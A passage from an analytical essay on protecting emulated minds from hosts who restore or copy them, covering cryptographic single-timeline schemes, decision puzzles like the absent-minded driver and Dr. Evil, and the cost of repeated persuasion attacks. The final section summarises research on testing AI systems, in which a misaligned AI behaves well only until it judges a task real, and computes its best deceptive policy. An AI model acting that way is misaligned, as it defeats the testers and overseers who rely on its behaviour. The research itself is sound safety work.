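With four devices he could get around this by rewording the offer, since about one wording in 16 would give 0110 again. With 100 devices, he would need about 10^30 wordings to match a string he has already used. But if he prepares many versions of both offers in advance and looks for any two that match, he needs only about 2^50 attempts, or 10^15, which is within reach of existing machines. He can also change the string without changing the words, by listing the new devices in a different order. One match would get him only one extra try, but a cautious accountant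 would insist on 256 devices per step, which would put such a match far out of reach.

The host would use up 100 devices per message, or 20,000 in a conversation in which he sends 200 messages. According to Cryptography Engineering, a single USB token might contain thousands of them. If each token held 5,000, that conversation would use up four tokens, and a home that accepted an input every second around the clock would use up more than 1,700 a day. Losing the next 100 devices would also stop her for good, since her state accepts no others.

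Nobody seems to sell such devices. A 2022 post on Cryptography Engineering said its author knew of none, and the 2024 review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* says it remains unclear how to build them securely without quantum technology.

The blog proposes imitating a device that holds two secrets and reveals only one, using the counter lockboxes that phones already have, which erase a key after too many wrong passcodes. Alice sets up two lockboxes that allow one attempt each. She puts the first secret in one under the password "0" and the second secret in the other under the password "1", then shuffles them. An honest Bob who wants the first secret tries "0" on both, so one opens and the other erases itself. A cheating Bob tries "0" on one box and, if it opens, tries "1" on the other and gets both secrets. This works half the time, so the blog then uses many more lockboxes,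 such as 80.

### A secret that nobody can copy

Both of these designs require trust in whoever makes the hardware, while the third relies on a law of physics. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition. Reading it gives one of the two values and destroys the combination, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state.

Christiano's sketch uses functions that are hard to reverse and give the same output for two different inputs. Suppose 3 and 8 both give 5. A small quantum computer can hold a superposition of 3 and 8 without its owner knowing either number. If he reads it, he gets one of them, and finding the other is too hard. He can instead perform a different measurement, which proves that the machine held both numbers but doesn't tell him what they were. Either measurement destroys the superposition.

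The host's quantum computer would hold 100 of these superpositions as its secret. Before each step of the accountant's life, the controller would send the computer a series of encrypted operations that turn the old secret into a new one. The controller would then require measurements proving that the computer had carried out the operations and couldn't undo them. Running her on two different inputs would require two sets of results, but the secret can supply only one.

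Copying a mind with permission is easier under this proposal than with hardware tokens. The quantum computer expands the 100 superpositions to 400, the controller checks 200 of them, and each of the two copies gets 100 of the remaining 200.

Christiano gave this design "at least 85% odds" of working, but said that it needed new ideas and was on much shakier ground than the other two. He thought the encrypted operations needed an expert.

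The proposal fails if the host has a quantum computer large enough to run the whole home in superposition. Quantum computations are reversible until somebody reads the result. The host could make the accountant an offer, read only whether she accepted, and run everything backwards, returning both her and the quantum secret to their earlier state. Reading her answer would normally prevent this reversal, but if she was certain to refuse, the answer was never in superposition, so reading "no" disturbs nothing.

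Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila proved in *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) that quantum information alone can't produce one-time programs in general, even if some calculations are too hard for the attacker. Gupte, Liu and colleagues explain in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) that when a program's outputs are predictable, an attacker can run it, read the answer, undo the run and use it again.

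For an emulated person, the trick would require an enormous quantum computer, because a saved state of 1.3 petabytes is about 10 quadrillion bits. Christiano expects quantum computers with quadrillions of qubits eventually. Someone who had kept the accountant's current state and secret until such computers existed could make as many copies of her as he liked. She could protect her earlier states by having the quantum computer destroy and replace its secret from time to time.

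The protection also begins only when she sets up the secret. If a thief has an older state, he can start 1,000 copies from it and let each one set up its own secret. Every new message has to go through a quantum computer first, which means either keeping one on site or waiting for a distant one to respond.

### Quantum one-time programs since 2021

Cryptographers have since found a cleaner way to tie each step to a secret that works once. In a one-shot signature scheme, anyone can create a public verification key together with a quantum signing key. Signing a message destroys the signing key, so even the person who created it can't produce a second signature. Four researchers proposed the idea in 2020, but their security proof contained a fatal error. Shmueli and Zhandry gave the first construction with a proof based on widely studied assumptions. These include the existence of indistinguishability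 obfuscation, so one-shot signatures won't be practical until obfuscation is. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) describes a scheme that needs much less storage, because its public key is a single block, while the earlier scheme repeats a similar block many times.

Such signatures could replace the 100 devices in Christiano's second design. The host creates a one-shot key, and the accountant's state records the public half. When he sends her a message, he signs it together with the public half of a new key for the next step. If he later restores her, the old state requires a signature from the first key, which he used up by signing the original message. He can only send the same message again.

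In *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*, Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026) build something very similar for programs in general. The user can run the program on inputs he chooses, and it keeps its memory between runs, but he can't split it into two versions or return it to an earlier state. Their example is a company that lets a customer run its AI model on his own computer a limited number of times. The quantum part doesn't have to grow with the running time, which matters for a program that may run for decades.

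Their method can also move a program between computers using only ordinary messages. The new host creates a key, and the old host uses up his last key to sign the program over. This would solve a problem with Chomanski's idea that emulations could protect themselves by changing hosts. The old host could still keep a copy, but it would never run again.

Liu, Raizes and colleagues prove their result only in an idealised model, in which the attacker can use certain functions but never see their code. A real system would have to replace those functions with obfuscated programs, and their general guarantee can't hold outside the idealised model.

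One-time programs of this kind also can't stop someone from undoing a run whose answer was predictable. This puts the accountant's secret minimum price at risk, because she is nearly certain to refuse $10 and nearly certain to accept $1 million, so a buyer could undo either offer and try another. Adding a long random number to each of her answers wouldn't help, since the buyer could read only her yes or no without reading the number. Gupte and colleagues proved more generally that random-looking output isn't enough to protect a function. They described functions whose answers seem highly random but whose one-time programs reveal the whole function.

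Other research assumes, much as Christiano did, that attackers have weak quantum computers. *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) builds one-time memories out of qubits with no links between them, which should be relatively easy to make. These memories are secure if the attacker can run only a limited number of quantum operations in sequence. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC_0 Adversaries* (2025) assumes even weaker attackers, whose quantum circuits are very short and connect only neighbouring qubits. These assumptions could be reasonable for years, but perhaps not for as long as an emulated person hopes to live.

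Some researchers have avoided the problem by accepting errors. *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs* (2017) reports an experiment that ran small one-time programs on single photons, but the programs sometimes give the wrong output. A mind would need many millions of steps, so even rare errors would add up. Combining quantum states with simple hardware may work better. The 2024 review notes that one-time programs are possible with tokens that keep no record of earlier use, as long as the attacker can consult them only a limited number of times. Resetting such a token would not help him, because it has no record to erase.

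### Deletion, backups and isolation

A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that none of these designs stops a host from pausing or deleting the accountant. She can refuse to run without a guarantee, but then she doesn't run at all. Christiano argues that a host who can't exploit her has little reason to run her, and that not running is better than being forced to do whatever he wants. The reader agreed that this would remove the motive for offering cheap hosting in order to exploit customers. But he thought the protection mattered only against hosts who would exploit her but object to erasing her painlessly, and he wondered how many such hosts there would be. He suggested that a trusted agency could regularly check that every host was running the people in his care and still held an up-to-date state of each.

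As with a version counter, backups elsewhere are of little use because they count as old states. The reader noticed one exception, which is that someone could start the backup and feed it every input the accountant had received since, in order and with the original signatures, until it caught up with her last moment. The single timeline allows this because it repeats the same history.

The recording would be small compared with a saved state. At a megabit per second, enough for a modest video call, a year's recording would take up about 4 terabytes, while a saved state might take up 1,300 terabytes. An honest host could easily send a copy to her sister every day. But a hostile host would keep the recording to himself. Catching up from a year-old backup would also take a year of computing at normal speed.

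A less strict rule would let trusted people confirm that she was lost and authorise restoring an old backup. She would lose everything since that backup, which could be ten years. An attacker could also deceive or bribe those people into declaring her dead, and then return her to that state.

Another reader asked whether retreating into the home amounted to solitary confinement. Christiano replied that two people could each stay at home and have a call that felt like sitting in the same room. However, the host supplies the connection for such a call. Christiano accepted that a captive wouldn't get to talk to her friends, and could only pause herself or find something else to do.

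She could invite a friend to move in, but he would have to trust her as much as she trusts her host. If he brought his own encrypted home, the slowdowns would multiply. If each home ran 100 times slower, he would run 10,000 times slower than an unprotected emulation. Christiano would rather have them live on nearby computers and call each other. He also suggested that people could create their own companions, perhaps modified copies of themselves.

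He prefers the much simpler plan of owning the computer you run on. But he guesses that most people would move to densely packed computing "cities" to talk to each other without long delays, and would have to rely on someone else's machines. He expects trust to protect them there in most cases, without any of this cryptography.

### A public record that is expensive to fake

One reader proposed a way for emulations to notice repeated runs without special hardware. It uses a blockchain, a public record that many computers jointly keep and extend one block at a time. In the kind he had in mind, adding a block takes a great deal of computing, so producing a false extension does too.

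The accountant would refuse to run unless she could read the record and add to it. At regular intervals she would post her name, a hash of her current state and a pointer to her previous post, then wait for others to add many blocks before continuing. If the buyer had already run her from this state, she would find posts she didn't remember making, and she could stop. She could also use the dates on the blocks to work out how fast she was running compared with the outside world.

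The buyer could show her an old version of the record, from before his first attempt, but he would then have to produce the later blocks himself. The reader claimed only that this requirement limits how many different copies anyone can run for a given amount of computing. Exact copies would make identical posts, so she couldn't count the copies.

For the same reason, she should post after she hears the offer and before she answers. If she posts before she hears it, she makes the same post in every run from that state, and the buyer can reuse one set of fake blocks. If she posts afterward, each offer leads to a different post and needs its own fake blocks. He can't put all the posts in one shared set, because each run would then find the posts from the others.

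Suppose a fake block costs $100,000 to produce and she waits for six blocks before answering each offer. He needs 21 offers to find her minimum price. He could make the last one on the real record, but faking the blocks for the other 20 would cost him $12 million, and he would gain about $244,000. Honest buyers would also have to wait about an hour for each answer on Bitcoin, which adds a block about every ten minutes. That delay is acceptable for selling a share in a firm but not for an ordinary conversation, so an attacker could still use conversation to learn things about her that she would never put in a contract.

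## How a mind should choose when it cannot tell which run it is in

Unless something guarantees her a single timeline, the accountant can't stop a host from restoring her, and she can't count the runs. She can still decide how to respond, and her decision is in effect a policy for all the runs she can't tell apart. Economists and philosophers have studied this kind of choice through puzzles about people who forget or are duplicated.

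### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He isn't allowed to keep notes.

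He can't plan to drive past one exit and take the next, because he won't know which is which. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

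This is largest when p is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Suppose the driver planned always to drive on. When he reaches an intersection, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off would give him 0 or 4, an average of 2. That is more than the 1 he would get by driving on. He now wants to turn off, although he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed. If he does, he will turn off at the first intersection and get 0.

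The conflict remains even if the driver lets chance decide. If he drives on 2/3 of the time, he should think there is a 60% chance that he is at the first intersection, and the best probability of driving on is then 1/3. A driver who followed that rule from the start would average only 1. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise on the road is to drive on with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19, less than the 1.33 he would average by keeping to the plan he made in the bar.

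Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. In one solution they examine, the driver treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. If he will drive on there with probability 2/3, turning off now and driving on now have the same expected payoff, 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this is a paradox.

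The accountant faces a similar conflict when a buyer makes an offer for her share in the firm. Her secret minimum is $312,450, so if he offers $400,000 she gains $87,550 by accepting. But if her policy is to accept anything above her minimum, a buyer who can restore her will find that minimum and pay no more.

She would do better to choose a higher figure in advance and refuse everything below it. Suppose she thinks the share is equally likely to be worth any amount between $312,450 and $800,000 to him. Her best figure is then the midpoint, $556,225. A buyer with a saved state can still find it in about 20 runs, but he then has to pay it. But there is a 50% chance that the share is worth less than that to the buyer, in which case they miss a sale that would have suited them both. She also has to refuse the $400,000, even though this may be the only run.

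### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The absent-minded driver knows there are two intersections. Someone who may have been copied or restored also has to ask who she is or what time it is. The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) is the best-known treatment of this question.

Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, so both are now reading the same letter. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes.

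Dr. Evil's duplicate remembers the same life and can reason in the same way. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should therefore think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture, even if he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate.

Elga also discusses O'Leary, whose situation is closer to the accountant's. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. Elga points out that when O'Leary wakes at 1:00, remembering no earlier waking is no evidence about the time, since he will remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, the accountant's impression that a stranger has never called before would be the same after 5,000 erased calls. Unlike O'Leary, who knows he will wake twice, she doesn't know that there are other runs. Elga thinks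 people should trust their memories unless they have a reason not to, so the accountant's suspicion should depend on whether anyone could have restored her.

Elga's general principle, Indifference, is that two situations deserve equal probability if they belong to the same possible world and the person couldn't tell them apart. He rejects as absurd a broader principle that also covers situations in different possible worlds, because it would make you as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person.

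The accountant therefore can't use indifference to work out how likely it is that anyone is searching for her weak points. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that her host will search by running her 1,000 times, and that otherwise he will run her once. When the phone rings, she might put the chance of a search at 1%. Or she might count each possible run separately, which gives 1% × 1,000 against 99% × 1, or about 91%. Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar question, the Sleeping Beauty problem. She doesn't have to decide between the two answers if she chooses her policy before the phone rings. She can compare how each policy would turn out for her with and without a search, and weight the two cases at 1% and 99%.

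### Replies to Elga

Elga supports Indifference with an argument about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. In a variant, they then let only one of the two wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still think heads 10% likely. That is consistent only if, before taking his waking into account, he thinks he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. If he were instead 90% sure he was Al, he would give 9% to "heads, and I am Al" and 9% to "tails, and I am the duplicate". His waking leaves only these two possibilities, so he would have to put heads at 50%.

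Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) think in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that this argument is circular. Someone who starts out 90% sure that he is Al should take waking up as evidence for heads, because in that experiment Al wakes only after heads. Claiming that he has learned nothing about the coin already assumes equal odds. Elga told them by email that the claim could serve as a premise if it was believable on its own, but they don't find it believable. They still consider equal odds reasonable when there is no reason to prefer any others, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his plans.

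Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), goes further and doubts that any exact probability is justified. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player has good reasons to give every number the same chance, but nobody has good reasons for an exact probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that whether one is the original is a matter of uncertainty, like the nuclear attack. A person could treat the two possibilities alike without giving each 50%, by giving each the same range, say 20% to 80%.

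Weatherson also explains how a coin toss can stop being an ordinary risk. Suppose Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears him celebrating. She now knows that the die and the winning horse match, so the roll has become as uncertain to her as the race. In the same way, once Al knows that heads means he is Al, the coin becomes as uncertain as his identity. Weatherson separately objects that, with infinitely many duplicates, equal odds would give each a probability of zero, and the zeros can't add up to the certainty that Al is one of them.

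These disagreements don't necessarily change what Dr. Evil should do. If his chance of being the duplicate is at least 20%, he should surrender whenever torture would be more than four times as bad for him as giving up his plan. But Weatherson also allows that the range might run from 0 to 100%, and then the probabilities don't determine whether he should surrender.

Elga himself worries about what would happen if people acted on Indifference. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that had the same experiences as his and would be tortured if they surrendered. On receiving the letter, he would have concluded that he was probably one of them. The Force could have responded by making thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil by making millions.

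A host could use the same trick on the accountant. At $1 an hour per copy, he could run 999 copies of her for ten minutes for about $167 and truthfully tell her that he will hurt every copy that refuses to give him her password. If she goes by the odds, she will conclude that she is almost certainly a copy and will probably give in. If he knows that she would refuse whatever the odds, he gains nothing by running the copies.

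### Making the attack unprofitable

Her policy doesn't have to be perfect to discourage an attacker who wants to make money. Suppose each run costs him c, success is worth V, and she gives in with probability q on each run. He needs 1/q runs on average, at a cost of c/q. The attack pays only if this is less than V, which means that

q > c/V.

An attacker who pays $10 per run for a chance at $1 million loses money on average if the emulated mind gives in less than once in 100,000 runs. If she gives in once in a million runs, he spends an average of $10 million to gain $1 million.

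| Cost of each run | Prize | The attack pays if she gives in more than |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 million | 1 time in 100,000 |
| $10 | $10,000 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 1.7 cents (one minute at $1 an hour) | $1 million | 1 time in 60 million |
| $600,000 (six fake blocks on a public record) | $1 million | 6 times in 10 |

A $10,000 bank limit on what she can transfer alone helps as much as making her 100 times harder to persuade. Without such a limit, at ordinary computing prices, she would have to be more reliable than anyone could reasonably expect. By analogy, the 0.2% rate at which Claude Opus 5 gave in to single attempts would be 200 times too high for the $10 case.

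To be deterred, an attacker also has to know that she rarely gives in, because he decides whether to attack based on what he believes about q, the chance that she gives in on any one attempt. Showing with 95% confidence that q is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failed attempts in a row. At $10 each, the test would cost $3 million, and if it found an approach that worked, the tester could sell it.

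She could announce her policy instead. In LoadBear's *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a piece of fiction set in 2040, an emulation lets anyone download and run him on published terms. The host must let him contact at least one of several named outside bodies without censorship and must not torture him. The host also needs his consent before restoring him to an earlier state and can't hold him to anything he agreed to while drunk. A copy has no incentive to cooperate with a host who breaks the terms, so a host thinking of cheating knows in advance not to expect willing work.

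Publishing the terms doesn't make the emulated person any harder to persuade, though. His starting state is public, so anyone can search privately for an approach that makes a copy forget his principles. A host can also fake a conversation with the Government of Canada, unless the copy can check the government's signature.

The calculation also fails when the attacker values success very highly or doesn't care about the cost. A government that values a list of names at $10 billion will accept one success in a billion runs at $10 each. An attacker who acts out of spite or enjoys making threats may not stop at any price. Being hard to persuade could then make things worse for her. If he continues until she gives in, and she gives in once in 100,000 one-minute runs, she goes through an average of 69 days of threats instead of one minute. She won't remember them, but if discarded runs matter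 morally, this is a serious drawback of firmness against someone it can't deter.

q can also rise as an attacker learns from earlier runs. Suppose the prize is worth $1 million, each run costs $10, and she gives in once in a million runs at first. At that rate, the attacker would expect to spend $10 million. But if every 10,000 runs of searching makes him ten times more likely to succeed, then after 20,000 runs, which cost $200,000, he succeeds once in 10,000. He then needs about another $100,000, so he wins the prize for around $300,000. She should therefore judge her policy by how she would respond to the best approach a long search could find, which is much harder to estimate than her response to a typical stranger.

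### Genuine emergencies

A rule strict enough to withstand repeated attempts will sometimes be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone the accountant loves needs urgent help, and that refusing would do harm she values at $50,000. Falling for a false emergency would cost her $1 million. If she never acts on an unverified emergency, she loses $5,000 a year on average. If she acts on any convincing story, a host with a saved state will keep trying until he finds one, so her average yearly loss is $1 million multiplied by the chance that she faces such a host that year. The strict rule is better only if that chance is above 0.5%.

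The driver did better by choosing at random, but that wouldn't help her much. If she acted on half of all convincing emergencies, she would fail half the people who really needed her, while the attacker would need only two tries on average instead of one. Chance helps the driver because he wants to do different things at the two intersections, whereas she wants to refuse the attacker every time. She would do better to refuse unless the message is signed with her sister's secret key.

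Anthropic gives its language model, Claude, similar advice in the constitution it published in January 2026. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which response policy would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Anthropic also warns that many people try repeatedly to make Claude misbehave, using false contexts, impersonation and clever arguments, and that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

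For a few kinds of catastrophic act, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse however convincing the argument seems. It accepts that refusing may occasionally be wrong, and considers reliability more important. The accountant's strict rule about emergencies has the same drawback and the same justification. The advice to imagine many senders fits her situation less well, because a single attacker can be responsible for nearly all of her runs and chooses each message after seeing how the last one failed.

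### Minds that expect to be tested

Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality while inside. He thinks an emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test, and so be especially loyal and reliable.

Suppose nine out of ten strange offers that reach the accountant are tests by her firm, and failing one would cost her a job worth $100,000. Taking a bribe then has an expected cost of $90,000, and she collects the money only one time in ten, so a purely selfish accountant would refuse any bribe below $900,000. The possibility of a test protects much less well against deception, because a good lie makes the situation seem ordinary. An attacker could even exploit her suspicion of a test by posing as the firm's security team and telling her that giving up the password is part of it.

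*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses such tests mathematically. Someone wants to give an AI system a task but doesn't know whether it shares her aims. Ordinary tests are useless against a clever system with different aims, because it will behave well until it knows the task is real. In the paper's model, the tester can erase the system's memory between tests and make the tests look exactly like the real task. The system then has to behave well with the same probability, g, every time.

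Suppose the tester gives it the real task only if it behaves well in all of N tests. A misaligned system gains R if it then behaves badly, loses 1 if it behaves well, and gets 0 if it never receives the task. Its expected payoff is

g^N × [R(1 − g) − g],

which is largest when g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). If R is 1, its best policy with one test is to behave well 25% of the time. With ten tests it behaves well about 45% of the time, and passes all ten only about once in 2,700 attempts. If R is 9, the real task is worth so much to it that it behaves well 82% of the time and passes about 13% of the time. It also behaves well 82% of the time in the real task, since it can't tell that this one is real.

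Chen and colleagues call these effects screening and disciplining. If the tester wants only to keep misaligned systems out, she can get as close as she likes to excluding all of them by adding tests. This holds even if the system gets unreliable clues about which stage it is in, or if she can't commit in advance to a decision rule. She does need to commit to one to get the full benefit of disciplining.

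A tester who can't erase a system's memories could randomize the number of tests, so that the system never knows whether the next task is real. This can work nearly as well as erasing memories, but only if she commits to it beforehand, because she must sometimes hand over the real task without testing first. If she can't commit, she does no better than if she had run no tests.

A guarantee of a single timeline would therefore take away a useful test from honest employers. Under Christiano's scheme, the accountant could still agree to be copied for testing, but her copies would know they were copies and would have good reason to suspect a test.
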